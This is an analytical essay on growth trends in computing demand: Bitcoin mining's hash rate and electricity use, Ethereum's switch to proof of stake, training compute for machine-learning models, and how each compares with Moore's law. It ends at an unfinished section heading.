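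Growth in electricity use has also slowed over the long run. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index* puts total use from January 2009 to July 2010 at 4.74 megawatt-hours, about as much as a large house uses. Use then grew by a factor of a little over four a year until 2021, and by a factor of about 1.2 a year from 2021 to late 2025. The data can't show whether growth has accelerated within the last few years. The surveys show growth of 17% in the year to June 2024 and then about 24% a year, but a change in the firms taking part could easily produce such a small rise. Electricity use has probably fallen in 2026, because miners are computing fewer hashes and are unlikely to have gone back to less efficient machines.

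### Ethereum's switch

Bashir and colleagues wrote that broad adoption of proof of stake "would effectively eliminate soaring demand" from mining. Under proof of stake, the network chooses who adds the next block from among people who have put up coins as a deposit. Guessing gives them no advantage, so they don't need fast machines.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, made this change on 15 September 2022 (Kutler, 2022, *The Ethereum Merge*). Miners had produced its coins mostly on graphics chips, because its founders had designed a puzzle that gave dedicated chips little advantage. According to Neumüller, the miners' combined hash rate fell in 2019 and 2020, climbed steeply in 2021 as profits rose, and stayed high until the switch. Fidelity Digital Assets shows that it then fell to zero within the time of a single block.

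Before Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, it drew about 2.4 gigawatts, or 21 terawatt-hours a year, about a fifth of Bitcoin's use. Neumueller estimates in *Ethereum After the Merge* that it now draws 0.90 megawatts, based on about 8,500 computers drawing about 105 watts each, measured at the wall socket. Electricity use therefore fell by a factor of about 2,700, with no loss of service.

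Some miners moved their graphics chips for a time to Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that had kept proof of work. The break-even formula shows why that couldn't last. The extra machines didn't increase the currency's total mining income, so miners were sharing the same money among many more hashes.

Bashir and colleagues were right about the solution, at least for Ethereum. Ethereum also shows that mining is weak evidence of demand for computing, because the computation disappeared without any user having to give anything up. A similar vote by Bitcoin's users would cut electricity use by around 180 terawatt-hours a year, though they have shown little sign of wanting one.

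### The fall of 2026 and the move to AI

Bitcoin's mining difficulty peaked at 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025, equivalent to a hash rate of about 1,116 EH/s. It fell by 20% to a low in mid-June 2026 and had recovered to 148.36 trillion by October. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) notes that difficulty had never stayed below a peak for so long. The longest earlier gap was 364 days, after the crash of 2011. The adjustment on 27 November left difficulty at 145.09 trillion. According to 品傳媒, Glassnode attributes the fall in hash rate to the lower coin price and thin earnings, which led miners to shut down their less efficient machines.

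AI may be adding to the fall by giving miners a more profitable use for their power supply. At November's prices, one megawatt of mining machines using 20 joules per trillion hashes earned about $476,000 a year and used $438,000 of electricity. An owner who can rent the site to an AI company for more than the difference has a reason to stop mining even while it is profitable. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports multi-billion-dollar AI agreements by Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf, with Hut 8's contracts worth $26.6 billion.

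These contracts cover future years, and the industry as a whole has moved more slowly. The Energy Mag reports that only about 10% of miners in Cambridge's second survey had allocated any power to AI or similar computing, although over 40% of the rest were definitely considering it. The share of firms may understate the change if the largest are moving first. But an AI data centre needs better cooling, faster networks and a far more reliable power supply than a mine, so conversion is slow and expensive. The coin price is probably still the main reason for the fall in hash rate.

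When a mining site converts to AI computing, it keeps using its building and grid connection but must replace the mining machines, because their chips can only hash. Hashing falls and AI computing rises. Data that cover only AI computing would show this as new demand, though some of the electricity was already powering computation.

### A hash as a unit of computing

Hashing counts as computing demand under the 2022 paper's definition, whether or not anyone benefits from the result. One hash takes a few thousand simple operations on whole numbers and none of the floating-point operations that AI researchers count in FLOP, so there is no natural way to convert between the two. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance puts Bitcoin's computing power orders of magnitude above what the world's top 500 supercomputers combined could probably achieve. That comparison covers only hashing, and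 mining machines can't do other work such as weather forecasting.

Converting hashes to cycles is no easier, because an ordinary processor needs thousands of cycles for each hash, while a dedicated chip has many small circuits that can each finish roughly one hash per cycle. The 434-fold jump in 2013 would therefore be far smaller if measured in cycles. Electricity is the easiest basis for comparison. Bitcoin's 190 terawatt-hours in late 2025 equalled about 39% of the IEA's estimate for all data centres that year. Mining is therefore a large part of computing by energy use, and it has recently stopped growing.

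## What the training of machine-learning models shows

Growth in the computing used for model training, the last of the 2022 paper's three examples, did accelerate, but about a decade before the paper appeared. Training compute for notable models doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. The 3.4-month doubling time behind the paper's claim came from only 15 models, and the largest runs had fallen far behind that pace by 2021.

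### How to estimate training compute

Developers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, so researchers work it out from other details. One way is to count the operations. To process a piece of data, a neural network multiplies each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, for a total of six. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so their training compute is roughly

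C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies both methods to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a major contest in 2012. The rule of six operations per parameter doesn't work for image networks, because they use the same parameters at many places in a picture. OpenAI therefore counted the multiplications directly.

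| Method | Calculation for AlexNet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image × 2 operations × 3 (to include the adjustment) × 1.2 million images × 90 passes | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Counting chips | 2 chips × 1.58 trillion operations per second × 5.5 days × 33% utilisation | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The two methods don't always agree this well. They differ by 40% for a Google project that searched for good network designs. The estimate for Google's translation system involves a good deal of guesswork. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research version but went through it once instead of ten times, so OpenAI multiplied its figure for the research version by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. OpenAI aimed for each model's estimate to be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

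When training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of two equals about five months of growth. That hardly matters over a decade, but it can falsely suggest or hide a change in the growth rate in the most recent year. The estimates also leave out trial runs, since developers seldom report how many times they trained a model before the final version.

### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's sample runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, published in October 2017. OpenAI picked well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold over the period, and the best-fitting line shows it doubling every 3.4 months, or growing by a factor of 11.5 a year. The original post, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI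 results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law. OpenAI later changed these figures to 3.4 months and two years. The 2022 paper took the 3.4-month figure from the AI Index.

According to OpenAI, most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Large training runs typically used one to eight GPUs in 2012–14 and ten to a hundred in 2014–16. Researchers can make that jump cheaply once, but each further tenfold increase in computing means buying ten times as many chips or running them for longer.

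OpenAI thought the trend could last for several more years. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year, so "absolute limits remain far away". But at a growth factor of 11.5 a year, they weren't very far away. The hardware cost would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in five years, or a little under six if chips got cheaper by a quarter each year.

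Others questioned the trend early on. Less than two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and began by asking what would follow if it continued. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, plotted newer models on OpenAI's chart and found that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. The compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled in three years, while the trend would have meant about ten doublings. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

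Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month doubling was over. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero until July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, a training run on the trend line would have used about 70,000 times as much computation as Grok 4's, one of the largest runs with a public estimate. Although the record had stalled, a larger sample shows that training in general was still growing.

### A larger sample and a slower rate

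*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each had to learn from data, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or being used in an important product. The selection of models from 2020 on was subjective because they had had little time to collect citations.

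"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the history of training compute into three parts. Until 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, close to Moore's law. After that, it doubled about every six months for most models. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with AlphaGo. These used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the rest, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

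The group of very large models may explain most of the difference from OpenAI's result. OpenAI fitted one line to a few models, with ordinary ones at the start and very large ones at the end, so the jump between the groups became part of the slope. A hundredfold jump over five years adds a factor of 2.5 a year (the fifth root of 100). Multiplying this by the 4.4 a year that Sevilla and colleagues found for the whole field gives 11, close to OpenAI's 11.5. A tenfold jump would give 7. The calculation is rough, but it shows how a one-time step can look like very fast steady growth in a short series.

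Sevilla and colleagues write that they aren't confident in the distinction between very large models and the rest. They first picked out the very large models by eye, then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. They also warn against fitting trends to record-holders, because outliers dominate those trends. In their own data, the record for training compute doubled about once a year from 2015 to 2022, but without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master it grew about as fast as it had between 2010 and 2015.

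These results were public several months before the 2022 Amherst paper, so the best evidence available at the time indicated a doubling time of about six months for the field and ten months for the largest models, rather than 3.4 months.

Several of the same researchers went on to found Epoch AI, which now tracks frontier language models, defined as those among the five largest by training compute when released. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train these models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% range 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

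### One break or several

The table brings these estimates together. The ranges are 95% intervals, except in the last row.

| Period | Models | Doubling time, months | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 milestone models | 21.3 (16.2–31.3) | 1.5 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 milestone models | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) | 4.4 |
| 2010–2016 | The 20 earliest of those | 5.3 (3.9–8.5) | 4.8 |
| 2016–2022 | The remaining models | 6.7 (4.9–10.0) | 3.5 |
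| Late 2015–2022 | 16 very large models | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) | 5 |

The break around 2010 is beyond reasonable doubt. The continuous growth rate rose from 0.39 to 1.49. Based on the ranges in the table, this difference is about ten standard errors, which passes even the stricter threshold for a scan. The exact date is less certain, because Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden change in the data, and moving the start of the fast period to 2012 barely altered their results.

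The growth rate shows no sign of a further rise between 2010 and 2022. The continuous rate was 0.33 lower after 2016 than before, with a standard error of roughly 0.37, so the data are consistent with constant growth or a modest slowdown. The last row doesn't establish a new acceleration either. Its factor of 5 is a little above 4.4, but the ranges overlap, and frontier language models are a narrower group than milestone models of all kinds.

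For the largest models alone, whether growth has accelerated depends on where the series starts. The record for training compute grew by a factor of about 12 a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, 1.2 a year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, and 4.2 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. A series that starts in 2018 therefore shows a strong acceleration around 2020, while one that starts in 2012 shows a slowdown. The fairest reading is probably that the record moved far ahead of the field in 2016 and 2017, grew slowly while other models caught up, and then grew at about the same rate as the rest of the field.

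Some papers describe growth at a constant rate as if the rate were rising. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which argues for training models on large numbers of phones and other small devices, states that training demands have grown since 2010 "at a super-exponential rate of 3.9× per year". Growth by a constant factor each year is ordinary exponential growth, so "super-exponential" here seems to mean "very fast".

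The same paragraph does contain a claim that growth accelerated, to 12.8 times a year from 2022. That figure is hard to reconcile with the largest known runs. Sevilla and colleagues' fitted line for very large models reached 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. Growth of 12.8 times a year from there would have produced a run of about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Actual growth from the fitted line to Grok 4 was about 6.6 times a year, and even that overstates growth, because it compares a trend line with a single very large model.

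### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known and estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet and 1,600 times that used to train GPT-3.

Figures for 2026 are much harder to find. Epoch AI's trend page reports that compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At five times a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to September 2025. So although Epoch AI updated the page in November 2026, the trend may include little data on the latest models.

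The chip-counting method gives a rough estimate of how large a training run could have been. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 33% utilisation, the run would take about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fivefold growth a year from Grok 4 would reach almost the same figure in November 2026. The trend was therefore still physically possible, but this estimate does not show that anyone carried out such a run. SpaceX could equally have used the chips for many smaller experiments or for running finished models.

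A threefold error in either direction would put growth in training compute since Grok 4 between 2.2 and 11.5 times a year. That range includes both a sharp slowdown and a return to the pace OpenAI described in 2018.

The definition of a training run has also become less clear. After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that succeeded. The model generates long answers during this stage, so a formula based on the number of tokens in the pretraining data misses a growing share of the computation.

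### Whether falling loss means more compute

Companies don't disclose their training compute, but one might try to infer it from how good their models are. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published unusually useful data for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models and proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

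Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discuss OpenAI's chart, and Raschka explains how loss is calculated. The model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

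OpenAI measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

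More compute could in principle produce such a break. Researchers have found that loss follows a power law,

L = L₀ + A × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the lowest loss any model could reach, and A and b are constants. If C has a continuous growth rate r, then loss falls each year by about

b × r × (L − L₀)

The last term shrinks as models improve, so loss can fall seven times as fast only if r rises at least sevenfold. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would then have had to grow by a factor of at least 5⁷, or about 78,000, a year. Nobody can build data centres that quickly, so on this assumption most of the break must come from better methods.

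But OpenAI's pretraining compute probably wasn't growing fivefold a year. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The forum commenter gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) considers it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If its pretraining compute had been growing by only 30% a year, a sevenfold rise in r would mean growth of 6.3 times a year, which is close to the industry's normal rate, so more compute could explain the whole break.

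gw's own explanation combines both causes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the base model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had built up in the meantime and then quickly used computing capacity that it had been unable to use for pretraining before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it fits the timing and needs no new source of rapid progress.

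It may not be possible to fully separate the effects of compute and methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs 3.7 times, a combined gain of about 1.9 times a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's, and they suspect that better data matters less for large models. They also argue that the main value of better designs was to make much bigger runs workable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly warns that a few changes that work better at larger scale may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. The improvement from such a change depends on compute and method together, so it can't be divided into a share for each.

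The break itself may also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the loss if the chart doesn't correct for it. Mowshowitz himself thinks an artefact is unlikely. The loss curve of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives some support for a real change. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

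Better methods and a return to larger runs probably both sped up OpenAI's progress. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed, because its chart plots loss against date rather than compute. Raschka asked for a chart of loss against compute. Until OpenAI publishes one, the break in loss is not evidence that growth in training compute has accelerated across the industry.

### How much longer runs can get

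Developers have raised training compute by using more chips, using faster chips and training for longer. Training time will probably be the first of these to stop growing. Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models released after 2020 that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% range 1.3 to 1.5). It attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. The share since 2020 looks smaller, at about a fifth, if the 1.4-fold yearly growth in training time is compared on a logarithmic scale with the 5-fold yearly growth in training compute.

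A run can be too long to be worthwhile because chips and methods keep improving. Imagine a developer that wants the best possible model on a fixed date. Starting T years before that date gives T years of training, but with the chips and methods available at the start. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys rises by a factor of 1.35. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start later.

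On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Some developers could be further from the limit. gw writes that outsiders usually estimate the biggest runs at three or four months. If run length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, going from four months to 8.6 would take more than two years.

If training time stopped growing and everything else continued as before, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Using Epoch AI's estimate that longer training accounts for a third of the growth, it would fall to 2.9. Developers could make up the difference by building data centres faster or by spreading one run over several sites. Both get harder as runs grow, and the cost of the largest runs is already rising quickly.

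Faster progress in methods would reduce the best length for a training run, to 5.7 months if methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range. So if the 2026 break in loss came mainly from better methods, and methods keep improving at the new rate, developers have a reason to shorten their runs.

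## How to compare the series with Moore's law

Bashir and colleagues wrote that cycles in mining and model training were growing "much faster" than Moore's law. For training, this is still true by a wide margin. For mining, it was true until about 2019 but not in the two years before the paper appeared, and in 2026 the hash rate fell. But Moore's law describes the number of transistors on one chip, while both series add up the work of many chips. Such a total can outgrow Moore's law just because people buy more chips, and that is the main reason training compute has done so.

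### The forecast and its revisions

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components (such as transistors and resistors) on a chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 in 1975. According to *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), he based this on the largest number of components that Fairchild could fit on a chip at the lowest cost per component in each year from 1959. He drew a line through just five points and extended it by ten years.

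The forecast came true. In 1975, Moore added newer products such as microprocessors and memory chips to his data and cut his estimate of future growth to a doubling every two years. This lowered the annual growth factor from 2 to 1.41.

The popular doubling time of 18 months came from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel. House expected speed to double sooner than the number of components because clocks were getting faster too. Clock speeds rose from about 5 million ticks a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, but levelled off soon afterwards at about 3.5 billion. House's figure then no longer had a basis, though people went on quoting it. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives 32-fold growth and doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold. Bitcoin's hash rate grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year from the end of 2019 to November 2025, which is faster than doubling every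 two years (a factor of 1.41 a year) but slower than doubling every 18 months (1.59).

### Where transistor counts stand in 2026

Measured by transistors per chip, Moore's law still roughly holds. Laws gives nearly 5 million transistors for an Intel Pentium in 1995 and over a billion for the largest AMD and Intel processors in 2010, a growth factor of about 1.42 a year. He gives over nine billion for an Nvidia chip in 2015. According to Nvidia, its newest AI chip, Rubin, has 336 billion, so the growth factor since 2015 is about 1.39 a year.

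But Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, joined in one package. Each die is already about as large as the printing equipment can make in one exposure. The growth factor since 2015 is only 1.30 if we count a single die. Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, also has two dies, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that Rubin has about 62% more transistors than Blackwell.

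Growth in transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, has slowed much more. The most advanced process in volume production is N2, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2025. Its densest circuits hold an estimated 313 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 238 million for Intel's competing process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. TSMC engineers Yeap and Lin describe N2 as a "full node benefit", meaning a whole generation of progress, with a density gain of just over 15%, which would take about five months at Moore's pace.

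The next few years look similar. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists a density gain of 7–10% for A16, a version of N2 for data-centre chips due in volume in 2027. A14, due in 2028, should be 20% denser than N2 for a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits. Over three years, that is a gain of about 6% a year, whereas Moore's law would multiply density by 2.8 in the same period.

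Moore's forecast was also about cost. Conte, Foster and colleagues (2020), in the white paper *Advancing Computing's Foundation*, describe Moore's law as the doubling of transistors per chip "for similar cost" and treat the era it made possible as ending. Joining two dies doubles the number of transistors in a package, but the buyer pays for twice as much silicon. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power use and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl", even as chip makers struggle to meet record orders.

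### Three benchmarks with one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least three rates of improvement, which suit different questions.

| Benchmark | Growth factor per year | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.41 (the 1975 version) | How complex can one chip become? |
| Price-performance | 1.49 (AI chips, 2023–2025) | Will people have to spend more on hardware? |
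| Energy efficiency | 1.31 (full load, after 2000) | Will electricity use rise? |

The price-performance figure comes from Epoch AI, which divided the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. To compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths, it multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score.

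The 90% range for the annual growth factor is 1.36 to 1.66, which includes the 1.41 of Moore's law. A longer comparison gives the same result. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast. It therefore does about 37 times as much per dollar, which is growth by a factor of 1.49 a year over nine years. The factor per chip is higher, at 1.80 a year, because it doesn't account for the rise in chip prices.

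Price-performance has kept up this pace despite the slow growth in density partly because designers get more arithmetic out of each chip. Rubin's matrix units, for example, do twice as much work per clock cycle as Blackwell's. But peak arithmetic speed is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the work of running agents depends on moving data quickly, which peak arithmetic speed doesn't measure.

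Energy efficiency depends just as much on the choice of task. Nvidia advertises that Rubin does up to ten times as much agent work per unit of energy as Blackwell, with only 62% more transistors. The tenfold gain is a best case for one kind of work, so the slower rate that Koomey measured at full load is a safer benchmark for computing in general, although it predates today's AI chips.

### One chip and many chips

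If a company replaces all its chips every two years with the same number of new ones, each twice as powerful, its computing capacity grows exactly as fast as Moore's law. If it buys 10% more chips each time, its capacity grows faster. Computing capacity should therefore grow faster than Moore's law in any growing industry whose chips improve at Moore's pace.

For a training run, the total is

C = n × p × t

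where n is the number of chips, p is the number of operations each does per second and t is the length of the run. The growth factor of C is the product of the other three growth factors. Epoch AI estimated each from large models released since 2018:

| Part | Growth factor per year | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
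| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 |

The first three factors multiply to only 3.6, because developers disclose different details for different models. But the speed of each chip grew at exactly the pace of Moore's law, so all the growth beyond that pace came from more chips and longer runs. Longer runs will probably stop adding to growth within a few years, and any growth beyond Moore's law would then have to come from more chips.

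### How much of the growth is spending

Dividing the growth into price and spending gives a similar answer. The computation in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, so

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Dividing 5 by 3.5 implies that computation per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.49 measured for AI chips. On a logarithmic scale, increased spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute. If spending stayed constant, training compute would grow at about the pace of Moore's law.

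The close match is partly luck. The 90% range for compute growth is 4 to 6, which puts the remainder between 1.1 and 1.7, and Epoch AI gives no range for the cost figure. An earlier and more detailed study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), estimated that spending grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% range 2.0 to 2.9). It covered 41 models released from late 2015 to 2023 that were among the ten largest at release, and counted the electricity for each final training run and the value that the hardware lost during the run.

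Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of Google's own chips, because Google didn't sell them. Without the models trained on those chips, the annual growth factor for cost rises from 2.4 to about 3. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year over roughly the same period, cheaper computation contributed a factor of 1.75 a year on the first cost figure and 1.4 on the second. Chip prices alone probably can't explain the 1.75. Cottier and colleagues assume that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.38 a year, but they note that this leaves out one-time gains from using numbers with fewer bits. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier. On either cost figure, higher spending explains more than half of the growth in compute.

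The split for AI chips in general has varied a lot from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars.

| Growth factor | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Computing power bought | 3.8 | 3.1 |

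In 2024, buyers got more computing power mainly by spending more. In 2025, better price-performance contributed slightly more than higher spending did, because buyers switched to Blackwell chips. (Epoch AI's separate count in H100-equivalents gives a 2025 growth factor of 2.7 for computing power, probably because it rates the new chips differently.) Price-performance improves in jumps like this, so comparing a single year's growth with Moore's law can mislead. An analyst who looked only at computing power bought would also miss the sharp slowdown in spending growth.

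Spending can't grow this fast forever. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million, and buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. If the cost of the most expensive run grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If it grew 3.5-fold, it would reach nearly $5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and that its spending is still growing 4-fold a year. That spending includes running models for customers, so rising sales can pay for some of it, but at that rate Anthropic would be spending $1 trillion a year by about the end of 2028. If training budgets grew by 50% a year instead of 250%, training compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year, and with flat budgets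 it would grow only 1.4-fold.

### Splitting the growth in mining

Bitcoin's hash rate equals the electricity miners use multiplied by the hashes they get from each unit of electricity. Electricity use is a fair stand-in for the number of machines if the average machine's power draw stays about the same.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that mining efficiency improved by 24% and electricity use rose by 17% in the year to June 2024. These figures imply that the hash rate grew by about 45%. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounted for nearly 60% of that growth. If the 24% is the fall in energy per hash, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.32 and its share was closer to two-thirds.

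Over the next 18 months, electricity use grew by 38%, according to The Energy Mag. Energy per trillion hashes fell from 28.2 joules to roughly 20, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.4. Better chips and additional machines therefore contributed about equally to the growth in the hash rate, which rose by a factor of about 1.56 a year. That is faster than Moore's law, although efficiency improved by a factor of only about 1.26 a year.

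In the year to November 2026 the hash rate fell by 8%. Machines in use rarely get slower, so the number running probably fell by at least as much. But the size of the drop depends on the month chosen. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) reports a 30-day average in late October of almost 1,100 EH/s, about the same as a year earlier.

### The series side by side

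Only a count of computation can sensibly be set against Moore's law. The last column says why the other series don't qualify.

| Series | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Compared with Moore's law (1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 1.61 | 1.5 years | Faster |
| Data-centre compute instances | 2010–2018 | 1.26 | 3 years | Slower |
| Training compute, milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4 | 5.6 months | Much faster |
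| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | Much faster |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | Faster, but a flow |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 2014–2019 | 3.2 | 7 months | Much faster |
| Bitcoin hash rate | End of 2019 to November 2025 | 1.5 | 1.7 years | Slightly faster |
| Bitcoin hash rate | Year to November 2026 | 0.92 | Falling | Slower |
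| Cloud spending | Year to Q3 2023 | 1.18 | 4.2 years | No sense: dollars, not computation |
| Cloud spending | Year to Q3 2026 | 1.55 | 1.6 years | No sense: dollars, not computation |
| Data-centre electricity | 2010–2018 | 1.007 | About 100 years | No sense: efficiency gains already taken out |
| Data-centre electricity | 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 4.4 years | No sense: efficiency gains already taken out |
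| Companies focusing on cloud-native apps (75%) | 2022 | One reading only | – | No sense: a share with a ceiling |

The comparison with Moore's law depends on the unit. Cloud spending in 2026 had a growth factor of 1.55, above the 1.41 of Moore's law. The computation bought would have grown 2.3-fold if computation per dollar had improved at the AI-chip rate of 1.49, but only 1.4-fold if rents had risen by 10%. Electricity use grows only when computing grows faster than efficiency, so the natural benchmark for it is a growth factor of 1.

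Even the instance count, which measures something close to computation, can mislead when compared with Moore's law. Instances grew more slowly than Moore's law between 2010 and 2018, but the number of servers in data centres still rose by 3% a year. Better chips alone hadn't met the extra demand, partly because the average instance had probably become larger.

### What "faster than Moore's law" establishes

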